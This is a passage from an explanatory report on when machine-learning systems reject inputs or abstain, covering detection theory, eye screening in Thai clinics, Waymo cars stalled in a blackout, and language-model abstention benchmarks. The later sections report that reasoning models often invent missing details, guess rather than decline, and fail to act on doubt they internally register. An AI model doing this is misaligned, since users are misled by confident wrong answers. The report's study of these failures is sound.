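| TDS learning | Unlabelled sample | Any change of inputs, same labelling rule | Accepting a test set with high error, rejecting one without shift |
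| Learnability of OOD detection | None | Unknown classes | Accepting OOD inputs, rejecting or mislabelling ID inputs |
| Tramèr's theorem | None | Any change up to size e | Wrong answers on changed inputs, rejecting or mislabelling the original |

A PQ learner succeeds where Fang and colleagues prove detection impossible, partly because it is given the test inputs and partly because its task is easier. It can accept a noisy image of a cat if it labels the image correctly, and it isn't penalised for rejecting inputs that never occur in training. The detector that Fang and colleagues study has to recognise every input from an unknown class, even when its features overlap with those of known classes.

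PQ learning is compatible with Tramèr's theorem, even though Rejectron's guarantee holds when someone who knows the training data and the classifier chooses the test inputs, with no limit on how much they change. Rejectron chooses what to reject after it has seen those inputs, and it limits errors only on that test set or on new inputs from the same distribution. A robust detector has to be right about every possible changed input, including ones chosen after its threshold is fixed. Tramèr's construction depends on this requirement, because its search may find an input x′ that no test set contained, and Rejectron's guarantee doesn't cover such an input.

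Both results also depend on rejection being acceptable. In Tramèr's definition, a detector succeeds on a cat if it labels the original photograph correctly and rejects every altered version. If rejecting an altered version counted as a failure, the detector would have to label every version correctly. It would then be a robust classifier, and the factor of two would disappear. Similarly, a PQ learner that had to label every test input would again face the undetermined labels in the first interval example.

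## What happens in deployed systems when an input is rejected?

Rejecting an input helps only if the fallback is better than the model's answer. Most systems pass the input to a person or a simpler system, stop safely, or repeat the measurement, and each of these options has drawbacks.

| Fallback | Example | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A doctor reads a scan | Staff time and a wait | Too many rejections arrive at once |
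| A simpler system | A car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop | Slower or cruder behaviour | The simple rule doesn't fit the situation |
| A safe stop | A car pulls over | An unfinished task | The car has nowhere safe to stop, or blocks others |
| A repeated measurement | A patient retakes a blurred photograph | Usually seconds or minutes | The cause is in the patient, such as a cataract |

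The theory of when to stop usually leaves these costs out, but they largely determine whether a detector is worth using.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1% are out-of-distribution (OOD). Its detector accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs and has an FPR95 of 51%, the lowest that any detector reached on the very hard Fi-ImageNet-1k images. It flags 4,900 of the 10,000 OOD inputs and misses 5,100. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 ID inputs, or 49,500. Only 4,900 of the 54,400 flagged inputs, about 9%, are OOD.

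If a person needs 30 seconds to check each flag, checking them all takes about 453 hours. Ten of every eleven flagged inputs are familiar, so the person may start to approve them without looking carefully.

Even if the detector caught all 10,000 OOD inputs at the same threshold, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because it would still flag 49,500 ID inputs. For half its flags to be correct while it caught 4,900 OOD inputs, it would have to flag only 0.5% of ID inputs instead of 5%. If OOD inputs made up 10% of the total, 52% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

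Checking familiar inputs that were flagged by mistake can still be useful, since the model may have mislabelled some of them too. The unfamiliar inputs can help improve the next model. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers of self-driving systems store and label the OOD data they detect and add them to the training set. They also recommend assessing how severe a shift is before triggering a fallback, which could reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

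### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. Thai nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that results for apparently normal images typically came back within one or two weeks. Google built a system to assess the images in minutes, and the researchers observed it in 11 clinics over eight months.

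The system gave no answer if an image fell below a quality threshold. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, partly because nurses often took them in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the images. They were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image.

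Slow internet connections added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

Rejecting a fifth of images doesn't by itself show that the threshold was too strict, because people reject many such images too. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, readers judged 3% to 27% of images ungradable. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, three groups of graders found 11% to 20% of their images ungradable.

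When a retinal image is too poor to grade, clinics usually refer the patient, because about half of these patients have significant eye disease. A dense cataract, for example, can block the camera's view of the retina, and a patient with one should see a doctor anyway. But if the image is poor because the room was badly lit, a referral may achieve nothing. The best fallback therefore depends on why the image is poor, and a quality score alone may not show the reason.

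In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that Google's researchers changed the fallback during the study. Instead of automatically referring every patient with an ungradable image, eye specialists began to review the images alongside the patients' medical records. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but it took up the time of the specialists whose workload the system was meant to reduce.

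Thailand had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and the health ministry aimed to screen 60% of these patients each year. If the system rejected images from a fifth of the 2.7 million people screened and those cases went to specialists, each specialist would have 2,700 additional cases a year.

In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), specialists checked every image from 7,651 patients, an even more expensive safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate at finding sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the specialists. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identified, was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. This is good evidence that the system could perform the task. But the 31.5% of patients referred include those with disease, poor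 vision or ungradable images, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals the rejections caused.

### Retaking a photograph

Repeating a measurement works well when the person is still there and can easily fix the problem. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (2022) tested TrueImage, which checks the photographs patients take for remote medical appointments and prompts them to retake poor ones. In a pilot with 98 patients, only 65.3% of the first photographs were of good quality, and most of the others were blurred.

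Patients could try up to four times. They took 1.7 photographs on average and spent an additional 30 seconds doing so. The tool eventually accepted a photograph from 85 of the 98 patients. For the other 13, it selected the best photograph available, which they could still submit.

This detector's AUROC was only 0.82, but it was useful because poor photographs were common and a false alarm delayed the patient by only a few seconds. *TrueImage* (2020) reports that an earlier version could reject about half of poor photographs while keeping about 80% of good ones. If 35 of 100 photographs are poor, that version would flag about 18 poor photographs and 13 good ones. More than half of its flags would be correct, compared with 9% in the example with rare OOD inputs.

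The pilot was small, and these results concern the quality of photographs. They don't show that patients got better diagnoses.

Repeating a measurement can also require extra preparation. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a clinic that used eye drops to dilate patients' pupils when the first images were ungradable, then photographed the eyes again. This takes longer, but patients can have the second photograph without travelling to a specialist.

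### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

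Many cars therefore needed help at around the same time. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, based on data that Waymo gave the state regulator. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. City officials said that each stoppage counted had lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

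The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a hearing on the outage in March 2026. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent up to 53 minutes on hold, so the hotline, which was the fallback for stalled cars, was overloaded too.

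Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can handle 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once in every 40 minutes of driving, about 20 requests arrive each minute, and there is little waiting. If a blackout makes each car ask once in every 10 minutes of driving, the cars initially send 80 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can handle, and a queue forms.

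The queue then grows until 400 cars are stopped and waiting and the other 400 send only 40 requests a minute. Each request takes about ten minutes to clear. Halving the number of requests or doubling the number of assistants would remove most of the delay. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants but declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real fleet.

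Chow's rule assigns a constant penalty to each rejection, but here the penalty rises with the number of cars waiting. If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the threshold for proceeding is 90%, as in the earlier example. If congestion makes each rejection five times as bad, the threshold falls to 50%. The threshold may need to be higher at a real dark intersection, because a collision can be far worse than a delay. Still, a confirmation rule that makes sense for a few cars can be too cautious for a large fleet in a blackout. Waymo acknowledged that its rule dated from early deployment and needed to change with the fleet's size.

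Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request remote assistance. Its engineers can now send the whole fleet notice of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without contacting an assistant. In effect, Waymo replaced some rejections with more robust behaviour. It also promised better emergency procedures. These matter because a remote assistant cannot help a car that has lost its connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted cellular networks.

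Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. This is partly convincing, because a larger or better organised support team could have shortened the queue. But the length of the queue also depended on how often the software requested help.

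Making a system stop less often creates the risk that it will continue when it should stop. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). There is no public evidence that the changes after the blackout caused these errors. But the errors do show that a fallback for uncertainty cannot help when a car wrongly decides that it can continue.

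Case reports like these are not enough to determine whether rejection did more good than harm. Nobody has published how many of the cars' requests were necessary or how many collisions the waiting prevented. Journalists are also much more likely to report on a blocked fire engine than on an assistant who prevents a mistake, so news stories can't be used to estimate how often rejection works. A photograph's quality score and a car's request for confirmation also differ from a benchmark OOD detector, so these cases are stronger evidence about overloaded fallbacks than about the accuracy of such detectors.

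### Unequal rejection across groups

Even when rejection makes a system more accurate on average, it may help some people much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets with known spurious correlations. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, answering fewer inputs lowered the worst group's accuracy.

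One of their datasets consists of chest X-rays, which doctors check for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis, since their condition may be untreated, but the system doesn't send their scans to a radiologist when its confidence is high.

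Jones and colleagues explain the effect with a signed confidence, m. Its size is the classifier's confidence, and its sign is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. If the system rejects inputs with a confidence below τ, its accuracy on the rest is

P(m ≥ τ) / [P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)]

Suppose m is normally distributed in each of three groups, with a variance of 1 but different means, and τ is 1. With the paper's confidence measure for two-class problems, a τ of 1 means rejecting predictions with a probability below 0.88.

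| Mean of m | Accuracy without rejection | Share rejected | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 67% | 32% |

The second and third groups have more of their inputs rejected, and their accuracy improves less or even falls. If the fallback is slow or requires travel, as it did in Thailand, they also face delays or travel more often. Selective risk averaged over all groups would not show these differences.

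More robust training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues used group DRO to train models that had similar accuracy across groups before rejecting any inputs. Rejecting uncertain inputs then improved accuracy for every group. However, group DRO required group labels during training, which a developer may not have.

### What regulators require

Transport rules commonly require both good performance and a safe response when a system reaches its limits. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to recognise when it must return control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as slowing to a stop. Being able to hand over control doesn't exempt the car from the requirement to drive safely while it is in control.

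A car that stops in traffic may satisfy the wording of SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, without being safe. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as a safe fallback. Smith suggests that a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, which relies on a human as a fallback, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

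In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning treats robustness and input monitoring as separate objectives, so meeting one doesn't remove the need to meet the other. Applicants should test how a model performs under adverse conditions and also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which they have established its performance.

The rules for medical devices have focused more on accuracy. MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that neither US clearance nor the European CE mark explicitly required an AI system to improve patients' outcomes. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the first eye-screening system cleared in the US had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 patients. These figures don't show how many patients received no answer, which a clinic needs to know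 to plan its fallback.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to accepting a fallback as part of robustness. It lets developers make high-risk systems robust through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. But the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a system that rejected nearly every input would be unlikely to comply.

Regulators can also restrict where a system operates. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a taxi tried to pass a moving police roadblock. The ban keeps the cars away from conditions they have handled badly, without relying on them to detect each dangerous situation.

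Koopman wants regulators to test the fallback. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that after a badly handled blackout, they should require a company to prove it can manage an earthquake. Such a test would have to include blocked roads, failed communications and many cars needing help at once, because an assistant who can rescue one car may be unable to rescue hundreds.

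## Can language models abstain when they would be wrong?

Language models can decline many questions they would get wrong, but one of the best current models still guesses at more than half of the factual questions it can't answer correctly. Experiments with earlier text models suggest that looking for unfamiliar text is a poor way to decide which answers to withhold.

"Out-of-distribution" is hard to define for a large language model. Its training text is enormous and often undisclosed, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a question resembles anything in it. The model also writes its answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Screening therefore usually means *abstention*, where the model itself says that it doesn't know, expresses doubt or asks for more information. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue that detection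 still matters for these models because their training data stops at a cut-off date while the world keeps changing.

Unfamiliar text, missing knowledge and unanswerable questions call for different responses. If someone asks for the capital of France in a heavy dialect, which the model has seldom seen but may well understand, a good system would answer. If someone asks who won a local election last week, the answer exists but the model hasn't learned it, so a good system would look it up or decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question that nobody could answer as it stands. A dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good system would ask what the dog weighs.

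### Background and semantic shift in text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes background shift from semantic shift in text classification. In background shift, a form of covariate shift, the topic or style changes but the words that determine the label keep their meaning. A classifier of film reviews may receive book reviews, where "beautifully" is still praise. In semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

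They compared two detectors. One used a classifier's top softmax probability. The other used a language model trained further on the familiar text, and scored a text of T words by

s(x) = exp[(1/T) Σₜ log p(word t | earlier words)]

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each word. If a three-word text has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is the cube root of 0.01, or about 0.22. A low score means the text is unfamiliar. The table shows the AUROC of both detectors on some of the 14 pairs of datasets, and the classifier's accuracy on the new text where a correct label exists.

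| Familiar text and new text | Shift | Word probabilities | Top probability | Accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics, other news topics | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 | – |
| Four encyclopedia categories, other categories | Semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 | – |
| Short film reviews, business reviews | Background | 0.99 | 0.58 | 94.4% |
| Long film reviews, business reviews | Background | 0.78 | 0.67 | 95.4% |
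| Business reviews, short film reviews | Background | 0.99 | 0.86 | 88.9% |

Top probability was better on both semantic pairs, and word probabilities were better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. We would expect this because a classifier's output depends mainly on the words that help it choose a label, whereas the probability of a text depends on every word.

The word-probability detector separates short film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier labels 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% for film reviews. Rejecting 1,000 business reviews would therefore withhold 944 correct labels to prevent 56 errors. The low AUROC of top probability on this pair is arguably a good sign, since the classifier gave high probabilities to labels that were usually correct. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model to the new domain may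 be better than detection when the shift is mostly in the background, although they favour a more cautious approach where errors could do serious harm, as in healthcare.

Both detectors also fail on some kinds of shifted text. On examples with "and true is true" added five times, the word-probability detector had an AUROC of only 0.20. Language models give repeated phrases a high probability, so the altered text looked more familiar than the ordinary text. The top-probability detector was close to chance, at 0.52.

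Li and colleagues found that detectors based on a classifier's outputs can miss almost an entire new dataset. They used a model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, four detectors accepted 95% to 96% of inputs from SNLI, which has the same task but draws its sentences from image captions. They also accepted 83% to 88% of inputs from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. (The paper's main text gives 92% for QNLI, but its detailed results show the lower figures.)

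Accepting an SNLI input can be right, though. A different classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on Multi-NLI labelled 80.4% of SNLI correctly, compared with 84.8% of Multi-NLI. Rejecting all of SNLI would have discarded about four of that classifier's correct answers for every error. The result for QNLI is more worrying, because the model wasn't trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

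### Withholding answers in a new domain

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) made the clearest early comparison between detecting unfamiliar questions and detecting errors. They trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in a given Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on equal mixes of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, including ones with questions about news articles or trivia. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of those in each of the other datasets.

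On these mixes, when the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets. A single probability threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers from the other datasets.

Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, called a *calibrator*, to predict whether each answer was right. The calibrator used only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training examples came from SQuAD and one other dataset, but never from the new dataset in the test. They also trained an outlier detector on the same examples and inputs to predict whether a question came from SQuAD.

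They set each method's threshold so that 80% of the answers it gave were right. The table gives the average results per 1,000 questions. Without abstention, the model would answer 599 of them correctly.

| Method | Answered | Answered correctly | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 379 | 303 | 296 |
| Top probability | 482 | 386 | 213 |
| Calibrator | 561 | 448 | 151 |
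| Perfect error ranking | 749 | 599 | 0 |

The outlier detector withheld about half of the right answers, and the calibrator withheld a quarter. Since the two differed only in what they learned to predict, this is strong evidence that detecting errors was the better target for this model. Even with a perfect outlier detector, which accepted every SQuAD question and rejected all the others, the system would give about 405 right answers, fewer than with the calibrator.

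The calibrator's advantage carried over to new domains, but unevenly. The system answered 537 of every 1,000 questions when its calibrator was trained on SQuAD alone, and 561 when another dataset was added. The gains were larger when the added dataset resembled the test dataset. For example, training on either of two datasets built from web snippets improved results on the other, but no added dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

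Higher accuracy also requires withholding many more right answers. To get 90% of its answers right, the system with the calibrator could answer only 294 of every 1,000 questions, and it withheld about 56% of the right answers.

When examples from the new domain were available, training the model on them worked better than training the calibrator on them. Training BERT on 2,000 of these examples and using its top probability to decide when to abstain gave an average selective risk of 16.4% over all levels of coverage, compared with 17.9% for using such examples to train the calibrator. A developer who knows which domain is coming should therefore probably use the data to improve the model's answers. The calibrator is more useful when the next domain is unknown.

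Kamath and colleagues also tested whether these methods could identify questions that the passage didn't answer. The system with the calibrator scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Training BERT on unanswerable questions barely improved its ability to withhold wrong answers to answerable ones. A model can evidently be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

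### Questions without a definite answer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. The questions come from 20 datasets and cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the question is subjective, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the asker's intention is unclear. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems, including the numbers needed to answer it.

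The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1, a family of open models, abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science questions. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often made it up and used it to reach an answer. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Extra reasoning can make a model harder to manipulate, but doesn't necessarily make it more likely to answer that a problem has no solution. The results for OpenAI's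 o1 were mixed, so the effect may not apply to every reasoning model.

A likely explanation is that this training rewards correct final answers to problems that always have one, so a model has no chance to learn that "the question doesn't give enough information" can be the best response. The researchers found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. It abstained less after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

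The models often seemed to have the information they needed to abstain. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on the difference. This resembles the case of the image classifiers whose features contained information that their detectors didn't use.

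Instructions can partly fix this failure. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models instructions describing when to abstain, the models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were inappropriate did not rise significantly. The researchers doubt that such instructions help a model reason better about uncertainty, but a user may not need that if the responses improve.

This is good evidence that more capable models don't automatically abstain better, but the figures are probably out of date because the models are from early 2025 or before. The language model that judged the responses was also right on only 88% of a sample checked by people, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

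### How often current models guess

More recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on more than 40 topics. It counts how many questions a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This rate is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly, out of those it didn't answer correctly. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rates, about 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high one. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, but the published scores imply a rate of about 57%.

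Like selective risk, this rate can be very low for a model that answers almost nothing. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis's lowest recorded rate on an earlier version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that has learned much less, and counts any partial answers as declined.

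| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Hypothetical cautious model | 20 | 3 | 77 | 4% | 13% |

Both models are wrong 13% of the time when they answer, but Claude Fable 5.2 gives four times as many right answers as the cautious model. Its rate is high because there are only 21 questions it can't answer correctly, and it guesses at more than half of them. The cautious model still makes fewer errors in total, which might matter if each error did serious harm.

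A model can have a low hallucination rate without lacking knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon, at a higher reasoning setting, also had the best overall score on the test in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Models with equal knowledge can also differ in how readily they guess. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. For every 100 questions, Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49.

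The net score has its own bias, because it subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one and gives zero for declining. By Chow's rule, the best strategy is then to answer whenever the chance of being right is at least 50%. That threshold may suit a trivia quiz, but a doctor asking about a drug interaction would probably want a much higher one.

Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that at the test's launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, even though the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. These figures don't show how many right answers models now withhold, because gains in knowledge would hide any right answers lost to abstaining.

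These results concern factual recall, and a model that declines to answer obscure historical questions may still guess on an unfamiliar kind of task. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models' verbally expressed confidence generalised poorly, and one in which fine-tuning improved it. Developers should therefore test abstention on the intended task, and count the correct answers lost as well as the errors prevented.

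Abstaining is less of a drawback if the model can look up what it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge but low hallucination rates may work well in systems that send difficult questions to external tools. But a model needs some knowledge to search well. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a user asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, so a search for "Multi Client Persistence" wouldn't help.
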